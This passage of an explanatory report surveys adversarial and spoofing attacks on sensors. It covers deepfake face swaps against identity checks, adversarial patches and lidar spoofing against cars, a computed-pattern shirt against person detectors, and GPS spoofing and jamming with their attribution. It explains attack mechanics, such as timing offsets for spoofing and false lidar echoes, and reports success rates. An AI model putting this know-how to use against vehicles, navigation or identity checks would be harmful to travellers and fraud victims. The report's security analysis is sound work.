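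In the newer test in MITRE's catalogue, the red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification, streamed a deepfake into a mobile identity check. The deepfake was a live face swap and used no optimized pattern. According to MITRE, it got past both passive liveness checks, which only inspect the picture, and active ones, which ask the user to do something. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that the attack took place in a test environment.

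According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the steps, the team used an unmodified phone and an account registered with a victim's details. This attack needed much less access than the 2016 spectacles did. Unlike the prepared video used in Shanghai, a live face swap can also respond to an unexpected instruction. But MITRE again gives no success rate, and iProov has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

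### Does face-swap software count as an optimized attack?

Developers train face-swap software by gradient descent, which means that they repeatedly compute a gradient and adjust the model's weights to reduce its error. It might seem to follow that every face-swap fraud involves an optimized adversarial input. What matters is the quantity that the algorithm was improving. In simplified form, the two procedures are:

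Face-swap training: choose the weights θ to minimize difference(G_θ(x), v)

Optimized attack: choose the change δ to maximize score(x + δ, v), while keeping δ small

Here x is a picture of the fraudster, v is a picture of the victim, and G_θ is the face-swap model. Training makes the model's output look like the victim, whereas the attack produces a picture that still looks like the fraudster but gets a high score from the recognizer. The invented scores below show this difference for a recognizer that accepts any score above 0.6.

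| What reaches the recognizer | Whom a person would see | Score against the victim's photo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's own face | The fraudster | 0.10 | Rejected |
| Face swap | The victim | 0.80 | Accepted |
| Fraudster in optimized spectacles | The fraudster, in odd spectacles | 0.65 | Accepted |
| Lookalike's own face | Someone who resembles the victim | 0.62 | Accepted |

The face swap gets a high match score because it looks like the victim. A human guard who saw only the picture would make the same mistake, so the fraudster isn't exploiting a weakness specific to the recognizer. The spectacles do exploit such a weakness, because they fool the recognizer but would not fool the guard.

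Some face-swap models are harder to classify as adversarial or not, because their developers train them using gradients from a face recognizer that measures how closely the swapped face matches the victim. The model could learn to add details that raise the recognizer's score without improving the likeness to a human viewer, and those details might also work on a bank's system. Developers can make the swaps realistic in a similar way, by training a second network to distinguish generated pictures from real ones and training the face-swap model to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real.

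Even so, a criminal who rents the finished program doesn't compute an attack on the bank's system. Group-IB reports prices of $1,000 to $10,000 for face-swap software, so renting is probably common enough to have a going rate. Such a case could reasonably count as an adversarial example only if tests showed that the program's output scored much better than an equally good likeness made without using a recognizer.

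A face swap would more clearly count as an adversarial example if the tool also added a perturbation, a small change computed to fool the liveness check or a deepfake detector. Researchers have worked on this, for example in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection (Hybrid Attack)*, but no seized tool is known to have done it. MITRE's record of ProKYC, a program sold to criminals, describes fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos that defeat liveness checks, but mentions no such perturbation. MITRE labels the case an incident, although the steps in its record describe how a criminal "could use" the program.

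An investigator with a copy of the software could look for the added step. With only the video, the investigator could blur or compress it slightly and run it through the detector again. Fine adversarial patterns often lose much of their effect when the picture changes, as they did when Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed theirs. A good likeness should still pass. Spanish police seized an encrypted laptop in the Murcia case, and its contents might eventually show whether one suspect used the added step.

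The Brazilian lookalike scheme may come closest to exploiting a recognizer's own errors. Criminals there use face-comparison tools to find people similar enough to pass each other's checks, according to the OECD's *Criminals Use AI Facial Comparison to Commit Identity Fraud in Brazil* (2026). If a recognizer wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 100,000, a fraudster who compared one face with 1.95 million stolen photographs, the number of records in the Nanjing case, would expect about 20 false matches. The fraudster would search with the comparison tool as a substitute for the bank's model.

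The scheme isn't a confirmed case. An algorithm selects the face but nobody alters it, so it isn't an adversarial example as defined in the first section. If the fraudsters also adjusted a photograph automatically until the comparison tool scored it higher, they would have an optimized input by the transfer route. The evidence is also thin, because the claim comes from Serasa Experian, a credit bureau that sells fraud checks, through a summary that the OECD generated with AI.

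## Has anyone attacked vehicle sensors or public cameras with adversarial patterns?

Researchers have fooled car cameras and lidar many times, but no criminal or state is known to have used an optimized pattern against either. People who want to defeat street cameras generally use simpler means, such as reflective film on a number plate. The closest thing to public use is a shirt with a computed pattern that a German artist sells as a protest against police cameras, though it is not known whether the shirt works on them.

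### Three demonstrations that people retell as attacks

Researchers at the universities of Washington, Michigan and California (Berkeley) and at Stony Brook University made the 2017 stop-sign stickers and tested them on their own classifier. According to IEEE Spectrum, one version was a printed poster that subtly faded the whole sign. Others used stickers that passers-by might take for graffiti or abstract art. The classifier labeled a similarly altered right-turn sign as a stop sign in about two-thirds of the images.

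In a test published in 2019, researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on the road, and a Tesla on Autopilot followed the false lane towards the oncoming side. In McAfee's 2020 test, researchers used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35-mile-per-hour sign, and the car read the limit as 85. The tape is closer to hand-made evasion than to a computed pattern, because a person can see why a 3 with a longer bar might look like an 8.

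The systems in both tests are now old. McAfee used 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera that Tesla stopped fitting to new cars that year. A newer Mobileye camera read the taped sign correctly. Keen Lab tested Autopilot software from 2018, which Tesla has since replaced many times. This does not prove that current cars would resist a new pattern, so tests on recent models matter more.

### Altered signs and production cars

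*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently misled one commercial car, even though the researchers had no access to its sign-recognition model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose the four from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but didn't disclose which ones they tested.

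The team reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, including the one behind the 2017 stickers. They used each method to compute patterns on two substitute detectors, which gave six attacks for each type of sign. For each attack, they drove towards the altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

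| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Still remembered a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. In the original papers, the same attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% when transferred between research models. One of the three methods had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed against all four cars here.

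The low average understates the risk, because both successful attacks worked in all three runs. Someone who knew which model the victim drove could rent one, try all six patterns in an empty car park and use any that worked.

Part of the explanation for the failures may be that three of the cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute while the researchers hid it, and cleared it only when they drove past the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the camera might recognize the sign. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. In a simplified version with n independent moments, the chances of success are:

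Hiding a real sign: pⁿ

Creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of hiding the sign at any one moment, and q is the chance of creating a false one. Over ten moments, a pattern with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 35% chance of hiding it throughout, while a pattern with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Successive camera views resemble each other, so the real gap between the two is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues calculated that memory would cut the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even if the attacker had full access to the model.

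But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the only car that failed had it. The carmakers' models may differ too much from the substitute models.

### Newer attacks on driving cameras

An ordinary patch affects every passing car, so somebody is more likely to notice the attack. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a patch that works only when the attacker also shines a laser at the victim's camera. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a laser that flickers at the right rate leaves a coloured stripe across some rows. The attacker optimizes the patch and the laser settings together so that the detector errs when the stripe is present and behaves normally when it is absent.

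In digital tests on open-source models, attacks that optimized only the patch succeeded 15.2% of the time. Optimizing the laser settings as well raised the success rate to 41.8%, and modelling how laser light scatters inside the lens raised it to 94.4%. These rates are not for attacks on a car's own system.

For the moving tests, the researchers put a dashcam in a car, fed its video to the same open-source detectors and aimed the laser from about 50 metres away. They reported an average success rate of 91.9% for hiding signs and creating false ones at 5 kilometres per hour, counting only the best run of 50 consecutive frames out of about 300. In a separate test at 50 kilometres per hour, the patch hid the sign in 21 of 25 frames. A car with the kind of memory that Wang and colleagues found might recognize the sign in the other four, although nobody has tested whether so short a glimpse is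 enough. Creating a false sign worked in 13 of the 25 frames, which could be more dangerous because the car might remember the false sign too.

The attack also requires a lot of preparation. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can get the same model of camera as the car's and knows which types of detector the car uses. Without knowing the detector types, the attacker has to rely on an attack designed for one detector also working on another. They fooled a small robot whose detector they couldn't inspect, with an average success rate above 80%, but they didn't test a production car's driving system.

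*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack meant to steer a car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen that displays precomputed patches, picking each one according to the planned route. A front-facing camera helps the attacker obey traffic lights so that both vehicles follow the rules. The method hijacked 34 of 39 routes in a driving simulator. The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, so the result is weak evidence of how a full-sized car would respond.

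Optimized patches can look less effective next to plain squares. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) compared optimized patches on a stop sign with plain black and white squares. At 0.30 metres from a small research car, the largest optimized patches lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, from a baseline of 0.78. Plain squares of the same size lowered it by 0.23 to 0.27. At 0.60 metres, the large black square lowered confidence more than any of the large optimized patches, and at 0.90 metres nothing had much effect. An attacker who can get a patch close enough to work may gain little by optimizing it instead of using a plain square.

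### False echoes in lidar

A lidar sensor sends out a laser pulse and times its reflection. It calculates the distance by multiplying that time by the speed of light, then halving the result because the light travels there and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds indicates a surface about 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds and the sensor accepts it as an echo, a false point appears at about 15 metres. Enough false points in the right arrangement can look like an obstacle. False pulses can also displace genuine echoes, making a real object disappear from the data.

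Researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan tested such attacks on nine commercially available lidars and found weaknesses in both older and newer models, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. Some of the same researchers then tested the attack on moving vehicles. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes launching it from as far as 110 metres away. The attack made objects vanish from the lidar data of a vehicle driving at 60 kilometres per hour, and succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was within its braking distance of 20 metres.

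That is probably the strongest evidence that lidar spoofing could work at ordinary road speeds. But the researchers chose the vehicle and knew when its lidar would scan each direction. They worked at night on a private road they had permission to close. When they tested object removal on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, they kept to 5 kilometres per hour to avoid damaging the site.

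Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used electromagnetic interference instead of lasers to manipulate the output of off-the-shelf lidars. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to add or hide objects in controlled outdoor tests with a commercial sensor. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) attacks the software that works out a vehicle's position from its lidar data, so the vehicle may misjudge where it is, as it could after GPS spoofing.

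Few of these attacks depend on a weakness in a trained model. If an object's points never reach the detector, even a perfect detector will miss it. An attacker using a mirror doesn't need to compute gradients either. So proof that a criminal had blinded a robotaxi's lidar would, by itself, be evidence only of spoofing.

### Hostile use on the road

No known crash investigation, regulator's file or police report describes anyone attacking a vehicle with an optimized pattern or false lidar echoes. This is based on no systematic reading of crash and police files, only on the incident databases and the research literature. Those sources would probably include a fatal crash that investigators had publicly blamed on an optimized sticker, but could easily omit a minor collision in which a local police report mentioned one.

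In San Francisco, protesters immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This manual interference required no knowledge of the model and had an immediate, visible effect. By contrast, an adversarial pattern on a stop sign might not affect most of the cars that pass it, if the results of Wang and colleagues are typical.

### Number plates

Drivers have a motive to defeat cameras because an unreadable plate can save them a toll or a speeding fine. In Britain, "ghost plates" carry reflective film or raised characters that can make them hard for plate-reading cameras to read. Many of these cameras light the plate with infrared and rely on the contrast between the dark characters and the bright background. A film that changes how the plate reflects infrared can remove that contrast while the plate still looks nearly normal in daylight.

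These plates are in deliberate, widespread use against deployed systems, so they come closer to meeting the four conditions than anything researchers have done to cars, but they don't use an optimized input. The film obscures the plate in the infrared image itself, so a person looking at that image would have trouble reading it too. An optimized pattern would leave the characters clear to a police officer but make the software misread them.

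Prosecutions may not reveal which method a driver used. Florida's number-plate law, strengthened in 2025, covers any coating or other material that interferes with a camera's ability to record the plate, so it would apply equally to a reflective spray and a computed pattern. No known plate prosecution in Britain or Florida involved a computed pattern, but a prosecutor would not need to prove how the driver chose the design.

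### Protest lasers and face paint

During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, demonstrators pointed handheld lasers at police and their cameras. A bright beam can saturate a camera's sensor, leaving part of the picture without usable detail. This resembles jamming more than an adversarial example. L-HAWK also uses a laser, but at a chosen strength, because too much light can stop its patch from working.

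Face paint has a closer connection to machine learning. The artist Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* project, which began in 2010, used make-up and hair to break up the light and dark areas that face detectors of the time looked for. Protesters in London later wore similar paint on walks against face recognition. Harvey studied how the detectors worked, but a person designed the looks, so they count as hand-made evasion. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on far more varied pictures, so success against the older type is poor evidence that the same paint works today.

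### Clothing with computed patterns

Clothing is the only area in which optimized patterns have been used outside the laboratory. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, Thys and colleagues (2019) published a patch that a person could hold in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2, an early version of a popular open-source object detector, and released their code. Cloth is harder to use than a flat print because it stretches and folds as the wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-Shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World*, Xu and colleagues accounted for this movement when optimizing their pattern. Their shirt evaded YOLOv2 57% of the time in physical tests, compared with 18% for the best earlier method.

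The artist Simon Weckert began a project in 2025 that turned this research into a $77 shirt, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) explains that he trained the pattern himself with open-source code from an earlier research project and tested it against YOLO. The pattern draws the detector's attention away from the wearer and lowers its confidence that a person is there, according to a project description quoted by Dorn (2026) in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*.

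Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin. The pilot project there began in August 2026, according to Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*. Such AI cameras can detect people lying on the ground or behaving unusually. Weckert objects that such a system could send police after homeless people.

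An independent reporter has seen the pattern work. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a demonstration camera that drew a green box around him and labelled him "PERSON". The box vanished when he put the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. This is good evidence that the pattern can fool the detector in the demonstration, but weaker evidence that it would work on a shirt worn by someone walking, with folds in the cloth and a camera high above the street.

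Weckert calls the shirt an art project and warns that the result depends on the model, distance, angle and lighting. Dezeen goes well beyond his claims by writing that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt. Weckert photographed and filmed it at Kottbusser Tor, but the demonstrations use a generic YOLO detector, not the output of the police system. He writes that the authorities are keeping the system's manufacturer secret and that no outsider can verify how the system would respond.

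There is no public evidence that the shirt works on the installed cameras. A wearer can't find out by walking past, because the system's output goes to the police. If the system uses a detector similar to YOLO, the pattern might transfer. But in the car tests, patterns that transferred well between research models mostly failed on commercial ones, though street cameras may use software closer to the open-source versions. A convincing test would record the police system's output while the same people walked the same route in a shirt with the computed pattern, a plain shirt and a shirt with an equally colourful random pattern.

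The shirt is an optimized input that anyone can buy, but selling or wearing it as a protest isn't malicious. A wearer at Kottbusser Tor may want some concealment but has no intent to steal or harm. It would be malicious for a burglar to wear one to get past a security camera that alerts guards when it detects a person. The pattern's origin is public, so identifying the shirt would be enough to show that the input was optimized. Investigators would still need evidence, such as a message or search history, that the burglar chose it to fool the camera.

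## How well documented are GPS spoofing and drone jamming?

Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation are far better documented than any attack on a camera. Governments have traced the transmitters, UN agencies have named the states they operate from, and in April 2025 interference from Russia affected more than 41,000 flights around the Baltic. These attacks involve no machine-learning model, but they are a useful comparison for adversarial examples because researchers publicly demonstrated spoofing years before ships began to report it.

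### How a receiver works out its position

GPS is the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with the time and details of its orbit. A receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it matches the incoming signal, which shows how long the signal was delayed. Multiplying this delay by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds causes a distance error of about 30 metres.

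The receiver has a cheap clock, and it has to work out the error in that clock as well as its position. For each satellite i, the measurement is

c · tᵢ = distance(sᵢ, r) + c · b

where tᵢ is the measured delay, sᵢ the satellite's position, r the receiver's position, b the clock error and c the speed of light. The position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns. That is why a receiver typically needs a line of sight to four satellites, a requirement mentioned by Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*.

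In one dimension, two transmitters are enough. Suppose they stand at either end of a straight road 60 kilometres long, which a signal crosses in 200 microseconds. A car on the road can compute its distance from transmitter A as (60 km + c · (t_A − t_B)) / 2 and its clock error as (t_A + t_B − 200 microseconds) / 2.

| What happens to the signals | Delay from A (microseconds) | Delay from B (microseconds) | Computed position | Computed clock error |
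|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30,000 m | 0 |
| A arrives 100 nanoseconds late | 100.1 | 100.0 | 30,015 m | 50 nanoseconds |
| Both arrive 100 nanoseconds late | 100.1 | 100.1 | 30,000 m | 100 nanoseconds |
| A arrives 100 nanoseconds late, B 100 early | 100.1 | 99.9 | 30,030 m | 0 |

If only one signal is late, the receiver splits the extra 30 metres between its position and its clock, but an equal delay in both signals affects only the clock. To change the car's calculated position, a spoofer therefore has to imitate each transmitter separately, with the delay its signal would have at the false position. The civilian codes are public and predictable, so the spoofer can also send a copy that arrives before the real signal. A difference of less than 7 microseconds between the two delays is enough to shift the calculated position by a kilometre.

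A careful spoofer lines up the false signals with the real ones, makes them slightly stronger and then slowly shifts their delays. A cruder spoofer jams the receiver until it loses the satellites, then lets it find the false signals when it searches again. Jamming alone is simpler because it only takes enough noise to keep the receiver from finding a match for its code.

Both attacks are easy because genuine GPS signals are faint. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to a couple of light bulbs more than 20,000 kilometres away. Radio power falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so with a similar antenna it needs only a millionth of the satellite's power to deliver an equally strong signal. In practice it needs more, because a receiver can use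 the satellite's known code to detect the signal through considerable noise.

*Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reports signal measurements by six European governments near Russia's borders. Satellite signals arrived at −160 to −130 dBm and the interference at −120 to −80 dBm. Each 10-point increase on this scale means ten times the power, so the interference was 10 to 100,000 times as strong as the strongest satellite signal.

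Hunt notes that since 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have let users check whether the data in a signal are authentic. This makes it harder to fabricate a satellite signal, but it doesn't help a receiver when a jammer blocks the real signals with noise.

### What the official figures cover

The most detailed count comes from the governments of Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden. They told ICAO that interference from Russian territory affected 23,438 flights in January 2025, 28,010 in February, 29,877 in March and 41,282 in April. The share of flights affected in their airspace rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to about 27.4% in April 2025, and exceeded 42% in some areas.

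Two UN bodies have accepted that the source of the interference is in Russia. In March 2025, the radio regulations board of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, concluded that measurements had located it there. At its next meeting, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, the board noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure. Diena.lt's *Įpareigojo Rusiją nutraukti jos keliamus GPS radijo trikdžius* quotes Lithuania's regulator as saying that Russia didn't deny it and gave the same reason. In October 2025, ICAO's assembly of member states condemned Russia and North Korea for breaking the convention that governs civil aviation.

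The interference has continued despite all this. When the board considered it again in 2026, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported that it was now also affecting mobile phone services in some areas.

The board had more success with Israel. In early 2025 Israel said it had found no source on its territory matching complaints from Jordan and Egypt. After meeting both countries in July, it promised to transmit only under an imminent threat and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. Israel later told ITU that no complaints had followed. This is good evidence that its transmissions had caused the earlier complaints, even without a published location for each transmission.

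Global trends are harder to measure because the growth depends on what is counted. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has reported that the number of times aircraft lost GPS rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. But IATA (2026) reports that losses per 1,000 flights only doubled over those years, from 28.1 to 56.1. The rest of the increase probably reflects more flights in the data. The rate barely rose in 2025, to 57.1, though airlines may still add late reports.

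Reported GPS spoofing has risen 193% since 2023 and reported jamming 67%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). IATA's Nick Careen said that GPS interference began in the Middle East, reached eastern Europe with the war in Ukraine, and now occurs in India and Venezuela, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). India's government counted 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. The count began only when the regulator ordered airlines to report every disruption, so it doesn't show how common interference was before then.

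Pilots' reports alone would miss most GPS spoofing and jamming. PANSA (2026), the Polish air navigation agency, compared reports with automatic detections from December 2025 to May 2026. In May, pilots filed 243 reports, compared with 459 detections of spoofing and 3,505 of jamming. Over the six months, reports never exceeded 8.1% of detections. Some pilots may not bother to report events that have become routine, a concern of the pilots' federation president whom Hunt interviewed.

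GPS spoofing can set off a "pull up" warning at a safe altitude, shift the aircraft's position on the cockpit map by miles, or disrupt the clocks and weather radar, which use GPS data. The effects may continue after the false signal ends. As an example, six European governments cite an Air India flight in November 2024 that transmitters near Smolensk and Rostov spoofed before it entered European airspace. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, has issued standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use when spoofing occurs.

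### Why investigators can trace the source

Much of the evidence comes from the aircraft. An airliner broadcasts its position about once a second, with a rating of how reliable that position is, and anyone with a cheap receiver can record both. Jamming makes the ratings of many aircraft drop sharply at once, while spoofing makes aircraft report positions where they can't possibly be. Between November 2024 and February 2025, 293 flights broadcast more than 21,000 false positions along a circle around Rostov. Faulty receivers are unlikely to explain so many flights.

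The affected countries also sent out stations on the ground and in the air to measure the direction of the interference. The transmitter lies where lines drawn in those directions from two stations cross. The countries found several transmitters this way in Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk.

Stations can also locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. If a burst of noise reaches one station a millisecond before another, its source is about 300 kilometres closer to the first. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) used such differences to identify a source in space. On one day in June 2021, 58 stations recorded the same drop in signal quality, which lasted about three seconds. The stations were spread across Europe, Greenland and Canada, too far apart for a transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft to have reached them all.

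The researchers found 75 days with strong bursts of this kind between January 2019 and April 2026. They combined the drops in quality with recordings from two more receivers in Europe, compared the results with a catalogue of satellite orbits, and identified a group of Russian early-warning satellites. The bursts mostly fell in business hours on working days, so people probably scheduled them.

Why they did so is less certain. According to SoylentNews' *Mystery of GPS interference across Europe raises questions about Russian motives*, Humphreys suspects Russia was testing a weapon on a neighbouring frequency. Richard Bowden of the technology company GMV thinks the bursts may be short messages. His team independently traced them to at least two of the same satellites. The evidence for the source is therefore excellent, but it doesn't yet show a hostile purpose.

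Other methods help where there are few aircraft to listen to. According to Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, technologists in Ukraine mapped jammers using signal readings from smartphones attached to drones. Later, when Iran's airspace was closed to civilian flights, the same team found traces of interference around the country in radar satellite images.

### Ships at airports and a damaged airliner

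In June 2017 the master of a ship near the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that his GPS placed him inland, at Gelendzhik airport. At least 20 ships nearby had similar trouble, and the US Maritime Administration issued an alert. Because ships broadcast their positions, outsiders could see several vessels apparently gathered at the same airport. Nobody admitted responsibility, but one popular explanation is that somebody was spoofing GPS to protect a site from drones, since many commercial drones will not fly near an airport.

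In December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS as they approached Grozny in southern Russia, and tried to land without it. Something then damaged the aircraft from outside. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakh investigators found holes in the fuselage, and in October 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to the plane. Jamming did not cause the holes, though the loss of GPS may have kept the aircraft in a dangerous place for longer.

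The cause of an accident at sea can be just as hard to establish. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025. Hunt reports that two specialists considered electronic interference a likely factor, while the Front Eagle's operator called the collision a "navigational" incident. Ship-tracking data can show interference in the area, but establishing whether it misled the officer on watch also requires evidence of what the crew did and what they saw, including on radar and through the window.

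The largest recent case began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within a day, more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf had navigation trouble, according to the shipping-intelligence firm Windward. Some appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence, which evidently counted differently, recorded 1,735 events affecting 655 vessels by 3 March. The interference has continued. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

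The National treats Iran as the main culprit and says 98% of all recorded GPS jamming happens in the Gulf. That figure can't be right for both aviation and shipping, given the thousands of detections that PANSA alone presented for May. The attribution to Iran is also less certain than the attribution in the Baltic. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* say the UAE and Qatar may also be jamming to protect themselves from guided weapons, and Jacobs mentions American forces as another possible source.

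On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the southern North Sea lost GPS for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts the number at around 50, including seven that reported the problem while flying to Schiphol airport. Hexbird's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an analysis by a flight-tracking site, gives a figure of about 80.

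Hexbird also used the pattern of affected and unaffected aircraft to estimate that the jammer was at sea level, 150 to 200 kilometres north of the island of Texel. Jamming signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a transmitter at sea level can reach an airliner at cruising height from roughly 400 kilometres away, but a low-flying aircraft only from much closer. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area. Dutch air traffic control thinks jamming is likely, but nobody has established that any of the ships was responsible. Another site's daily map showed nothing unusual, presumably because 20 minutes of interference is too little to stand out in a whole day's data.

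### The flight of Ursula von der Leyen

Flight data makes a famous example of Russian jamming look much weaker. On 31 August 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen flew to Plovdiv, Bulgaria. According to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*, suspected Russian jamming disabled the plane's GPS, and the pilots had to circle for nearly an hour before landing using paper charts. Bulgarian authorities blamed Moscow but declined to investigate further. The Kremlin denied involvement.

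The tracking site Flightradar24 had recorded the plane's broadcasts. They showed a flight of 1 hour and 57 minutes, only nine minutes longer than scheduled, with a good GPS rating from take-off to landing. Bulgaria's prime minister then told parliament that the plane had spent about five minutes in a holding pattern and that its signal had been good throughout.

The broadcasts rule out an hour of circling and make a long loss of GPS very unlikely, though a brief fault in other equipment on board is still possible. Officials gave the first accounts, which reached the public before anyone had compared them with the data. Outsiders made that comparison in less than a day once they started. Russia does jam GPS elsewhere in the region, which probably made the story easier to believe.

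### Thieves, smugglers and a man in a pickup truck

Criminals mostly use jammers to avoid being tracked. Many lorries carry a tracker that finds its position by GPS and reports it over the mobile phone network. A thief who jams one or both signals can drive the lorry away while the owner is unable to follow it. Cargo thieves in Mexico did this so often that the country made unauthorized jammers a federal crime in 2020.

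In 2012, a small jammer in a passing pickup truck interfered with equipment at Newark airport in New Jersey. The driver had fitted it so that his employer couldn't track him, and did not intend to harm the airport. An American government agent traced the interference to the truck, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine of $31,875. The case illustrates how easily investigators can find a transmitter while it is switched on.

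Hunt cites a Royal Institute of Navigation report that some ships have manipulated GPS to falsify their own positions, so that they could evade sanctions or fish in protected areas. Like a fraudster who injects video into a face check, a captain who does this controls the device that supplies the false data. According to the same report, pirates have used false signals to steer cargo ships towards an ambush.

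### From the laboratory to the field

Todd Humphreys, one of the researchers who traced the Russian satellites, also led the best-known early tests of spoofing. In 2008 he and his colleagues described a portable spoofer they had built. In June 2012 his team at the University of Texas sent false signals to a small helicopter drone in New Mexico, with the American government watching, and made it descend. A year later, with the owner's permission, they steered an $80 million yacht off course in the Mediterranean, and the crew saw nothing wrong on their instruments.

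| Stage | Spoofing of satellite navigation | Optimized patterns against cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Working equipment or prints in a laboratory | 2008, portable spoofer | 2016, printed photographs |
| Test on a full-sized commercial vehicle | 2013, yacht | 2019, one production car |
| Credible reports of hostile use | 2017, ships in the Black Sea | None confirmed by November 2026 |

GPS spoofing was used in the Black Sea in 2017, nine years after it was demonstrated in the laboratory. Optimized patterns were demonstrated in the laboratory ten years ago, so the lack of a confirmed malicious case is unremarkable by that measure. It looks more significant if we count from tests on full-sized vehicles, because the Black Sea spoofing came four years after such tests, and seven years have passed since patterns were tested that way. One precedent can't establish a normal interval, and states may have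 spoofed receivers before 2017 without anyone reporting it.

Free tools exist for both GPS spoofing and attacks on cameras, so the availability of tools doesn't explain the difference. Software for generating GPS signals appeared in the mid-2010s and runs on radio equipment that costs a few hundred dollars. Code for attacking cameras includes, for example, what Thys and colleagues released in 2019.

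A better explanation is that every civilian GPS receiver expects the same published signal, so a spoofer doesn't need to know who made the receiver, and one transmitter can affect every ship or aircraft in range. Someone who prints a pattern to fool a camera has probably never seen the model it must work on, and most patterns failed in the 2024 tests on production cars. States also had an urgent reason to disrupt satellite navigation once cheap drones and guided weapons began to depend on it.

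The record of GPS spoofing shows that states and criminals will attack a sensor when doing so is cheap and useful, but it is limited as evidence about adversarial examples. A spoofed receiver calculates correctly from false signals, whereas a detector that misses a truck behind an adversarial pattern makes an error in processing an accurate image. The Baltic interference meets three of the four conditions for a confirmed case, with a deliberate actor, systems in service and plenty of public evidence, but it did not involve an optimized input.

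### Drones that no longer need the radio

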